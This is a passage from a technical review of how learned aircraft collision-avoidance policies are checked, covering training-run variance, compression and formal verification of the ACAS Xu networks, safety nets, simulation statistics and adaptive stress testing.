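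They tested the method on 19 combinations of learning algorithms and tasks, five of which used a deep Q-network. Beforehand, they trained 50 agents for each of 512 settings per combination, so that the optimisers could draw on stored results. On the 11 tasks where every method eliminated three-quarters of the initial shortfall, the new method needed an average of 194 training runs to do so. A version that always used 20 runs per setting needed 305, and a standard optimiser that ignored the variance needed 359. A version with only two runs per setting needed only 148, but ended with worse settings.

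Tuning on several seeds can prevent an optimiser from choosing a setting that was merely lucky with one. However, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that tuning on more than three seeds generally made the final agents worse, and that ten seeds made the search much harder. This supports repeating runs only for promising settings.

Che and colleagues tuned learning settings such as the learning rate and judged agents by the total reward they earned. Agents trained with different rewards cannot be compared by the rewards they collect, so engineers tuning a reward function would need a fixed outside measure, such as the Lincoln Laboratory score. Choosing α would then also be a safety decision. The method penalises unusually good runs as much as unusually bad ones, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly target rare events or failure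 probabilities. A setting with consistent results could still have an NMAC rate that was consistently too high.

### Making training runs agree

Hussing and colleagues tried to reduce the variation itself. Their policies choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). Here α is a different quantity, the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. If the Q-values from two training runs differ by at most d in some state, setting the temperature to d/κ keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies below 2κ. This method brings the policies closer together by making both less decisive wherever their Q-values disagree.

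A program training one agent has no access to the Q-values from another run, so it trains two Q-networks and uses the disagreement between them as a substitute for the disagreement between runs. The temperature starts high and falls as the two networks' disagreement shrinks. On 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, this cut the divergence between runs by about a factor of 100 with little loss of performance. Reducing the divergence further lowered the rewards by about 5% with one base algorithm and more than 10% with another. The actions chosen by different agents also became more alike, so added randomness doesn't fully explain the agreement.

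Collision avoidance would be a difficult case for this method. In the earlier alerting example, the lowest penalty left a gap of only 0.0003 between the Q-values for alerting and staying silent in a harmless encounter. If two runs disagree by 0.001 and κ is 0.1, the temperature is 0.01, and the policy would stay silent with a probability of 50.7% and alert with a probability of 49.3%. The two runs would agree closely, but both would choose almost at random. For the method to be useful, the Q-values would have to become accurate enough for the temperature to fall well below 0.0003, and Hussing and colleagues report that disagreement often takes a long time to disappear. Their tasks also involve continuous actions, such as the force applied to a joint, whereas the Lincoln Laboratory agent chooses among nine actions.

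## The ACAS Xu neural networks: proving properties of a frozen policy

Two training runs may produce different policies, but each frozen policy is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can try to prove properties of it as well as sample its behaviour. In aviation, most attempts have used a set of neural networks that compress the ACAS Xu table for turns. These networks learned to copy the table, so every grid point has a known right answer. This makes them an easier case than a deep reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error.

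### Compressing the table

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains why ACAS Xu needed a smaller representation of its score table. The original table for turns took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million points, with five scores each, still needed over 2 GB. Certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, and the team estimated that anything under about 120 MB would run on existing equipment. Decision trees using up to 100 MB were not accurate enough, because their advisories differed from the table's at more than 6% of the grid points.

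A neural network with about 600,000 weights needed only 2.4 MB but differed from the table at 2.02% of the points, or about 2.4 million states.

The main difficulty was near-ties between the best and second-best advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore used a training loss that penalises an error more heavily if it lowers the score of the best advisory or raises the score of another. The network trained with this loss reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, up from 72–74% with ordinary squared error.

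The single network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first version of this array was less safe than the table, and two changes to the training closed the gap:

| Measure | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
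|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 1,472 | 1,846 | 1,451 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67% | 57% | 65% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Encounters with an alert that stops and restarts | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The ACAS Xu table penalises "clear of conflict" when an alert is active and the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty changes abruptly at the boundary of this region. Because the networks are continuous functions, they reproduced the jump badly and also made errors elsewhere. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the networks' output with a formula.

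The other change involved "online costs", which adjust the scores in flight so that designers can tune the system without recomputing the table. One of them discourages the system from ending a strong turn too early. It changed the table's advisories as intended but affected the networks' advisories much less. The special training loss had widened the gaps between the best score and the rest, so a cost large enough to change the table's advisory was often too small to change the network's. Training the networks on advisories that already included the online costs largely fixed this. A compressed policy can therefore match the table at one setting of the costs and still respond differently when a designer changes them.

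The final networks had 21 fewer NMACs than the table, which could easily be chance. A network can do better than the table between grid points, because its output varies smoothly there while the table uses the nearest stored entry. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC. But nobody has checked the network's behaviour between grid points, and Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee it.

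### Stating a property

A formal property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the set. A program called a solver searches the set for an input whose outputs break the condition. If it finds one, engineers can replay it as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for the 45 networks. (Guy Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz of *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.) The third property forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching head-on. Its inputs are all the states in which

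- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead;
- its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite;
- the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. Lower scores are better in these networks, so the advisory with the lowest score is the one chosen. The property applies to 42 of the networks and excludes three that cover cases with no active advisory and at least 60 seconds before vertical separation is lost, when giving no alert may be correct.

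Aircraft in these states are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and will meet in less than a second. The strongest advisory is a turn of 3 degrees per second, which has almost no effect in that time. Only a plainly broken network would fail this test, so a network that alerts far too late could still pass.

### How Reluplex works

Each hidden node in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive (the node is active) or zero if it is not (the node is inactive). Once the state of every node is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether any input breaks the property. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method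 is fast on every network.

Reluplex avoids most of the combinations. For the third property it works as follows:

1. It looks for a violation, meaning an input in the set for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
2. It treats each node's z and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to disagree. The simplex method finds values that satisfy the linear equations, and the program then repairs nodes whose output is not max(0, z).
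3. It uses the limits on the inputs to calculate limits on each z. If z can only be positive, the node must be active and the program does not need to consider the other case.
4. After five repairs to the same node, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the node active and one with it inactive.
5. It abandons any case whose limits contradict each other. If every case ends this way, the property is proved. If some set of values satisfies all the constraints, it is a counterexample.

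Suppose z at one node lies between −1 and 2, and the node's output h feeds a second node whose weighted sum is 3 − 2h. If the first node is inactive, h is 0 and the second node's sum is 3, so the second node is active and needs no split. If the first node is active, h lies between 0 and 2 and the second node's sum lies between −1 and 3, so the program may have to split on the second node too. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the nodes, the calculated limits determined whether each remaining node was active or inactive.

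The third property held on all 42 networks, with an average of 11 minutes and about 1,240 splits per network. Other properties took much longer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
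| 3. Close head-on intruder: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 6. Distant intruder, not ahead: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was a state in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because they strongly favour the advisory already active, even when the intruder is far away, but the team decided that this was acceptable. People have to decide whether each counterexample the solver finds matters, and a certification authority would want to see their reasons.

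### Faster verifiers

Verifiers have become much better since 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on the same ten properties, which make 186 combinations of property and network. Each tool had 116 seconds per combination. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

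The first 45 combinations appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each, not counting start-up, while Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the ones it finished. Some of this difference comes from better hardware. The leading tools also use a different method, bound propagation, which calculates a range that each output must stay within for all inputs in a region. If the range is too wide to show whether the property holds, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

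A verification result can be wrong if the tool that produced it has errors. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and its developers acknowledge that rounding errors prevent it from fully guaranteeing its results. Three of the 13 competition tools received penalties on the ACAS Xu problems for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and one unfinished tool received 46 of those penalties. Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similarly simple check when a tool reports that none exists. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to supply proofs as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", or built by prompting an AI model.

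It is hard to predict how these tools would perform on the Lincoln Laboratory agent, which has 3,584 hidden nodes and 25 inputs, compared with 300 nodes and five inputs for the ACAS Xu networks. A large number of weights does not necessarily prevent verification, since α,β-CROWN solved all its problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But those problems concerned limited changes to particular images, while collision avoidance properties cover wide ranges of speed and position, over which many more nodes can switch between active and inactive.

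### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All ten properties concern the network's output at a single moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories. Each advisory changes the aircraft's positions and so affects the next one, a feedback cycle that engineers call the closed loop.

Reachability analysis can cover the whole sequence. It starts with a set of possible states and finds every advisory the networks could give in those states. It then computes the states the aircraft could reach one step later under each advisory, and repeats from that new set. If none of the sets contains an NMAC, no encounter that starts in the original set can end in one. The calculation slightly overestimates each set, so it can report an NMAC that cannot happen, but it cannot miss one that the aircraft model allows.

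Julian and Kochenderfer used this approach in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the networks in two simplified open-source systems, HCAS and VCAS, avoid collisions in closed loop. HCAS orders turns, and VCAS orders climbs and descents. In HCAS both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

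Bak and Tran reached the opposite verdict on an early ACAS Xu prototype in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid and works backwards from collisions to find starting states that could lead to them. One of their counterexamples includes these moments:

| Seconds until vertical separation is lost | Advisory | Distance (feet) | Bearing of intruder | Intruder's heading relative to ownship's |
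|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Weak right | 4,208 | 177° | −10.4° |
| 9 | Weak right | 2,750 | −155° | 0.1° |
| 7 | Strong right | 2,306 | −148° | 3.1° |
| 5 | Strong right | 1,787 | −141° | 9.1° |

Angles are positive to the left, and a bearing near 180 degrees means the intruder is behind. The positions imply that the ownship flies at about 960 feet per second and the intruder at about 1,200, so the intruder is overtaking it. At first the ownship heads to the left of the intruder's course, and by the second row it is about 1,160 feet to the side of the intruder's path. The right turn then reduces that distance to about 900 feet by the last row, where the network's output is a strong turn towards the faster aircraft's path.

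This encounter assumes that the ownship turns at exactly the ordered rate within a second and that the intruder flies straight, so neither a slow pilot nor a manoeuvring intruder can explain the failure. The networks' bias towards the advisory already in force may have contributed. Designers create such a bias deliberately when they penalise reversals. The advisories alone do not show whether the compression caused the fault, because the original table might contain the same ones.

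The earlier proof covers different networks and, for turns, much slower aircraft, so this result does not contradict it. But the result does show how little the ten properties cover. None of them applies to an intruder overtaking from behind shortly before vertical separation is lost, so a network could satisfy all ten and still fail in this encounter.

### Safety nets

A safety net handles only the disagreements between the network and the table. Engineers compare the two over the whole discretised input space and store the table's answer wherever they differ. In flight, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if there is none for the current input.

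Damour and colleagues introduced the idea in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the design divided the input space into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. For each box, a fast bound-propagation tool tried to prove that every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. Reluplex and another solver then tried the boxes that the first tool could not settle, and the system stored table entries for any box still without a proof. The two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases and needed only 162 and 39 KB of stored entries. The networks themselves reportedly took 122 and 218 MB, which is surprisingly large given that one had only 50 nodes per layer. The study covered a single pair of speeds and only the moment when vertical separation is lost.

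In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS. They trained each network on the entire table because they wanted it to memorise the table, then ran the network at every grid point and stored each wrong output.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
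| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Finding an advisory takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system needs only one each second. The design also makes variation between training runs matter much less. Christensen and colleagues trained each network five times and kept the best. A worse run would have needed more stored corrections, but the combined system would have given the same advisories.

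The guarantee applies only at the grid points. Before consulting the safety net, the system rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point, so it never uses the network's outputs between them. Rounding loses the smooth behaviour that may have helped Julian's networks outperform the table. Damour's proofs are stronger in this respect, because each one covers every state inside a box.

The reported savings also look larger than they are, because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, while HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. Their networks learned only which advisory is best, not the scores, so a plain array storing the best advisory in one byte per grid point would give the same answers in less space. The array would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. More compact storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to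 an estimated 20 MiB, but an array can also be packed more tightly. Networks may save more space at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of the ACAS Xu table, but they have not built a safety net of that size.

ACAS X uses the scores to account for sensor noise and for several intruders at once, and it applies online costs by changing the scores. A network that discards the scores and outputs only the best advisory cannot support any of these in the same way, so its designers would have to retrain it to change a cost.

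### Applying these methods to a reward-tuned policy

A proof about a network covers one set of weights. If engineers retrain the network, whether to change a reward parameter or to remove a counterexample, they must prove every property again, even if the new network's alert rate looks the same. The three Lincoln Laboratory agents from iteration 52 had identical rewards, but a proof about one would not apply to the other two.

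This was a serious problem when checking one property could take 50 hours. Tools can now check all ten properties on all 45 networks within hours, so engineers tuning a network of similar size could check every candidate during the search and reject any that failed. Passing would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour in general, because the search would have selected for networks that pass.

The properties must also be derived independently of the reward. If the reward penalizes alerts too heavily, a policy could satisfy a property derived from it and still fail to alert in dangerous encounters. Property 1 depends on the scale of the reward because it requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1,500. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but could make this property fail. It would not affect a property that specifies only which advisory has the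 best score.

Even well-chosen properties may not settle the main trade-off. One of the networks handles the case in which no advisory is active and the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. For an intruder straight ahead, the ten properties require this network not to report "clear of conflict" at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, for certain speeds and headings. The next property that applies to such an intruder starts at about 55,900 feet. Two fast aircraft closing head-on at 1,940 feet per second cover the distance between these limits in about 28 seconds. The properties therefore leave out nearly all of the range in which the network decides when to alert, and two policies with very different alert penalties could pass all ten.

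Designers could partly fill this gap by asking pilots and controllers how early and how late an alert can acceptably come in typical encounters, then writing both limits as properties. This would not work for the overall alert rate, because it depends on the traffic as well as the network.

Safety nets are the hardest of these methods to transfer because they need a table to supply the right answers. For the Lincoln Laboratory agent, that would be the joint table the team was trying to avoid. If the team could compute that table, it could fly a compressed version and would have much less need for the agent. Agreement with a table also does not prove safety, since the table is optimal only for the costs and model its designers chose.

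Closed-loop analysis needs only a model of how the aircraft move and a definition of failure, not a table, so in principle it suits a deep reinforcement learning agent better. But a large number of inputs makes it difficult. The HCAS networks have three inputs each, whereas the Lincoln Laboratory agent has 25, and dividing each of those 25 into just ten intervals would produce 10²⁵ boxes. Many combinations would be physically impossible, but an analysis of the full agent would still need a way to avoid examining the rest one by one.

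## Simulation and stress tests: how much evidence a low failure count gives

Engineers can also simulate a sample of encounters and count the failures. A low count can mean that the policy is safe, but it can also mean that the encounters were easy or too few, or that the engineers had already used them to choose the policy.

### Building encounters from radar data

The test encounters for the Lincoln Laboratory agent came from the laboratory's correlated encounter model. In *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe building it from nine months of data from more than 120 US radars, covering about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individual transponder codes. A filter similar to TCAS's threat test picked out about 400,000 close encounters. "Correlated" means that the two aircraft's movements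 may be related, usually because an air traffic controller has already stepped in. Separate, uncorrelated models cover aircraft that meet by chance with no controller involved.

The model has 16 variables, including altitude, airspeed, turn rate and the distance between the aircraft at their closest. Drawing each variable independently would produce unrealistic flights, such as aircraft that climb steeply and turn hard at the same time. The model therefore uses Bayesian networks, which give the probability of each value of a variable given the values of a few others. A program generates an encounter in three steps:

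1. It draws an altitude layer, then a class of airspace that suits the layer, then the aircraft types, their speeds and rates of turn and climb, and finally the geometry at closest approach.
2. It uses a second network to update both aircraft's turn and climb rates every second for 50 seconds.
3. It shifts and rotates the two flight paths so that, if nobody reacts, the aircraft pass at the chosen distance after 40 seconds.

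The simulator then flies the same encounter with and without the collision avoidance system.

Some pilots in the recordings were already responding to TCAS, and Kochenderfer and colleagues had no practical way to remove those responses. The recordings also include few, if any, uncrewed aircraft, so engineers need to take special care when they use the model to test drone systems, as in the Lincoln Laboratory experiment. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists a 2018 version of the correlated model and separate models for gliders, balloons, helicopter ambulances and drones. It still marks every pairing with an air taxi as unknown, in development or undefined.

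The NMAC rate can depend more on the choice of encounters than on the choice of system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results for one version of ACAS Xa on three sets of encounters, with NMAC rates of 0.017%, 0.036% and 1.9%.

### Risk ratios and hourly rates

The risk ratio, which divides the probability of an NMAC with the system by the probability without it, makes such results easier to compare. A ratio of 0.1 means that one-tenth as many NMACs happen with the system as without it, including any the system causes. To get a rate per flight hour, engineers multiply the probability of an NMAC in an encounter by the number of encounters per hour. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimate 0.021 encounters per flight hour, or one every 48 hours, although their printed counts give one every 45. This is a national average, and the rate in a busy terminal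 area could differ greatly. An error in the encounter rate changes the hourly figure but cancels out of the risk ratio.

How much ACAS Xa improves on TCAS depends on the mix of encounters. On the three encounter sets that Lee and colleagues list, ACAS Xa had 20%, 17% and 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS.

### The margin of error

The tuned Lincoln Laboratory agent had an NMAC rate of 0.0024 on a test set of 50,000 encounters. Taken as a plain share of the set, that is 120 NMACs. The standard error of a share p measured on n encounters is

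√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.0024 × 0.9976 / 50,000 ) ≈ 0.00022

and 1.96 standard errors either side give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0020 to 0.0028. The same calculation for ACAS Xu gives 49 NMACs and an interval of 0.0007 to 0.0013. The intervals are far apart, so chance in the choice of encounters would not explain the agent's worse result.

The precision of a failure rate estimate depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of encounters. With 120 failures the margin of error is about 18% of the estimate, and with 12 it is about 57%. A safer policy fails less often, so measuring its failure rate equally well takes more encounters.

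However, the published rates cannot be simple fractions of the test encounters. Cone and colleagues chose the test set so that half of its encounters would end in an NMAC without avoidance. If ACAS Xu had alerted in only 19% of them, its published alert rate, at least 30% of the encounters would have ended in an NMAC with no alert. Its published NMAC rate is 0.1%. Another agent's published rate, 0.0044496, would correspond to a fractional number of encounters, 222.48. The team presumably adjusted the results to represent ordinary traffic but does not say how. The interval above therefore illustrates the method and is not the experiment's true margin of error.

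### From a test set to ordinary traffic

Cone and colleagues had good reason to choose dangerous encounters, because only 544 of the first 50,000 in the original set, or about 1.1%, would have ended in an NMAC without avoidance. Each of the others takes just as long to simulate, and in most of them nothing happens.

To recover a rate for the original mix, engineers weight each half of the test set by its share of that mix:

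rate = 0.01088 × (failure rate in the dangerous half) + 0.98912 × (failure rate in the other half)

The table applies this to three hypothetical policies, each with 120 NMACs in the test set.

| NMACs in the dangerous half | NMACs in the other half | Unweighted rate | Reweighted rate | Reweighted risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.22 |
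| 0 | 120 | 0.0024 | 0.0047 | 0.44 |

The total count is the same, but the reweighted rates differ by a factor of about 90, so a report that gives only the total omits the most important figure. NMACs in the other half are more concerning because the system itself caused them, in encounters that are far more common.

If the published rates use these weights, the risk ratio is 0.22 for the tuned agent and 0.09 for ACAS Xu. But the untuned agent, which had a rate of 0.0134 during the search, would have a risk ratio of 1.23, which is worse than having no system. Either the untuned agent caused many NMACs or the team used different weights.

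Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual encounters. Ordinary traffic follows a distribution p, but engineers draw encounters from a distribution f in which dangerous ones are more common, and weight each failure by p/f. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest a distribution for TCAS studies in which 95% of encounters have a horizontal miss distance below 500 feet. About 17% of the samples are then NMACs if nobody reacts.

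That choice suits TCAS because its advisories are all vertical and hardly change the horizontal miss distance. It would suit the Lincoln Laboratory agent less well, because an agent that orders turns can steer an aircraft that would have missed by 2,000 feet into an NMAC. Only 5% of the samples would cover such encounters. The few failures found there would each carry a large weight, so each one could change the estimate sharply.

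In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues agree that a suitable distribution is hard to choose, and describe the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to find one. The program simulates a batch of encounters, fits a new distribution to those that came closest to failure, draws the next batch from it and repeats. Another approach is subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, the program might estimate how often aircraft pass within 2,000 feet, then how often those that do also pass within 1,000 feet, and so on, and multiply the results. If each of six stages has a probability of 0.1, the product is one in a million, but no stage needs millions of simulations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) cites work that combines subset simulation with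 a statistical model of how operating conditions depend on each other, so that the method spends less effort on implausible combinations.

### When there are no failures

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent encounter, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

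p = 3 / n

The rule of three estimates a 95% upper bound on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials without a failure. After 50,000 encounters without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.00006, or about one in 17,000.

Showing that a policy meets a target of one failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure. Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at about 75 million flight hours a year, so the fleet would need 40 years to fly that many. Simulation is much faster. At one encounter every 48 hours, three billion hours contain about 63 million encounters. Cone and colleagues could simulate 50,000 encounters in two hours on 1,000 processor cores, so 63 million would take about 15 weeks. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the policy to fix that failure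 would restart the count, because the result would be a new policy.

NMACs do not have to meet the one-in-a-billion target, so the rule of three is more useful here for specific faults that should never occur, such as a turn towards an overtaking aircraft.

Even 63 million simulated encounters without an NMAC would be evidence only about the simulator's aircraft, pilots and sensors. Flight tests check whether those are realistic, but they include far too few encounters to establish a failure rate. The two main developmental flight tests of ACAS Xa had 279 scripted encounters in total. In the original encounter set that Cone and colleagues used, 279 encounters with no avoidance would produce about three NMACs on average, so getting none in that many would barely distinguish a good system from no system. Katz and colleagues say that such tests are not meant to demonstrate safety performance.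 The ACAS Xa team used theirs to correct the simulation, find faults and get pilots' feedback.

### The winner's score

These calculations assume that engineers chose the policy before they saw the test results. But Cone and colleagues trained 441 policies, three for each of 147 reward settings, and tested the one they chose on the same encounters they had used to choose it.

The lowest of many noisy failure rates is usually below that policy's true rate. If all 441 policies had a true NMAC rate of 0.0024 and each faced its own 50,000 encounters, the lowest measured rate would be roughly 0.0017, about three standard errors below the true rate, even though that policy was no safer than the others. The real bias is probably smaller, since most of the policies did not perform close to the best and they all faced the same encounters. But with a shared test set, the search can also favour policies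 that happen to suit those encounters.

A policy that is good because of a lucky training run stays good once it is frozen, but a lucky draw of test encounters does not improve a policy's performance in service. Luck in training does matter for claims about the reward parameters. Cone and colleagues kept only the best of three runs for each setting, so the agent from iteration 124 entered the ranking with an alert rate of 42%, even though the other two runs with the same parameters alerted in practically every encounter. When they compared the runs, they rejected this setting as unstable. The winning setting, iteration 46, was steadier, with alert rates of 27%, 22% and 19%.

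The team also kept revising the scoring weights on NMACs, alerts and reversals as it learned which policies each set of weights favoured. This is reasonable during development, but it gives the search another way to fit the test set.

Testing the frozen policy on encounters not used in the search would remove most of the bias. The original set has ten million encounters, so plenty are available. Measuring a failure rate of 0.0024 to within 10% takes about 380 failures, or 160,000 ordinary encounters. Simulating these would take six or seven hours at the speed of the search, or roughly twice as long with the lookahead step that the team had removed. Encounters from the same model contain the same errors, so a second set from another source would help, like the artificial encounters in Smith's parallel-runway study.

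To support a claim about the reward parameters, the team would also have to train several agents with fresh seeds and report all of them. In both cases, the team should decide the number of encounters, the measures, their weights and the result that counts as a pass before starting. If a policy fails and engineers use the held-out encounters to choose its replacement, those encounters become part of the tuning set, and the next test needs new ones.

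### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random sampling is a slow way to find out how a good system fails. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for failures directly. Here the learning agent controls the surroundings instead of the aircraft's safety system. In the version by Lee and colleagues, it chooses how the pilots manoeuvre when no advisory tells them what to do, and its reward has three parts:

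- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), where p is the probability that the encounter model gives to manoeuvre x in state s.
- If the encounter ends in an NMAC, it receives a bonus.
- If not, it loses an amount equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So if the bonus is large enough, the most likely sequence of manoeuvres that ends in an NMAC has the highest total. Without the probability term, the search could make one pilot dive at the other aircraft.

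The search does not need access to the simulator's internal state. It chooses the random seeds that determine each second's manoeuvres, and returns more often to promising sequences by replaying them from the start. This let Lee and colleagues test prototypes of ACAS Xa that the FAA had supplied as compiled programs.

They searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft, both carrying ACAS Xa, and found NMACs from 18 of them. With three aircraft converging on a point, they found NMACs from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search.

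In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was below the other when it began climbing. In some three-aircraft cases, every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the system told all of them to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures required unlikely behaviour, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard against the advisory before obeying it.

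Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS Xa and TCAS side by side, looking for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found NMACs that occurred only with ACAS Xa from 10 of them, and only with TCAS from 22. This agrees with the larger random simulations, though the counts depend partly on how easily the search finds each kind of failure. The same comparison would be useful after retraining a learned policy, since it could find encounters that the old version handled but the new one does not.

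None of these counts is a failure rate. The 18 failures in 100 searches are about a thousand times the 0.017% NMAC rate of a later version of ACAS Xa in random simulation, because the search started from risky positions and chose manoeuvres to make them worse. The probabilities of the individual failures do not give a rate either. One path had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but that is the density of one exact sequence of manoeuvres, and a failure rate would have to cover every sequence that fails.

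A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. For the starting positions where the search found no NMAC, Lee and colleagues say that either none was reachable or the search missed it. The search found more failures when it had more computing time, so a result of no failures depends partly on how long the search ran.

### Stress-testing a learned separation system

Guo, Brittain and Wei, in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, applied the idea in 2023 to a learned system that keeps aircraft apart by adjusting their speeds. In each simulated episode, 30 airliners flew along two crossing routes. One, two or five of them were hostile, and a neural network trained them to get close to other aircraft. The comparison used hostile aircraft that changed speed at random. Each figure is the average number of aircraft per episode that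 came into conflict with another, over 200 episodes:

| Hostile aircraft | Trained to cause conflicts | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

Training made hostile aircraft much more effective when there were one or two of them, but hardly helped when there were five. The learned separation system was also vulnerable to aircraft that were erratic but not hostile.

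Guo and colleagues then removed the hostile aircraft and searched for speed limits that would cause failures. When the search could change both the minimum and the maximum speed, it found a setting with 5.4 failed aircraft per episode, about as many as five hostile aircraft had caused. Limits chosen at random caused at most 2.6. Both figures are the worst from a series of trials, so they are probably exaggerated. Still, a policy that fails when the speed limits change is a more practical concern than one that fails against pilots who want to collide.

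The reward in this study depends only on how close the aircraft come to each other. It has no probability term, so the weaknesses the study finds are not necessarily the most likely ones.

### Covering the operating conditions

Searches concentrate on conditions where failures seem likely, and random tests concentrate on common conditions, so both can leave parts of the operational design domain untested. This domain is the declared range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. Coverage measures how much of it the tests have reached.

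Stefani and colleagues developed a method and tested it on VCAS, the open-source system for climbs and descents. They divided each input into intervals, such as 30 feet of relative altitude or one second until closest approach, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advisory and holding the intruder's vertical speed fixed. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft were already separating vertically or were too far apart to meet in time, which left 76,416 combinations. For example, with ten seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, aircraft more than about 630 feet apart in altitude cannot get close enough for an NMAC.

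They then checked data from their earlier simulations, which were not designed for coverage. The 1.97 million recorded states fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. A large test can therefore keep repeating a small share of the possible conditions. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

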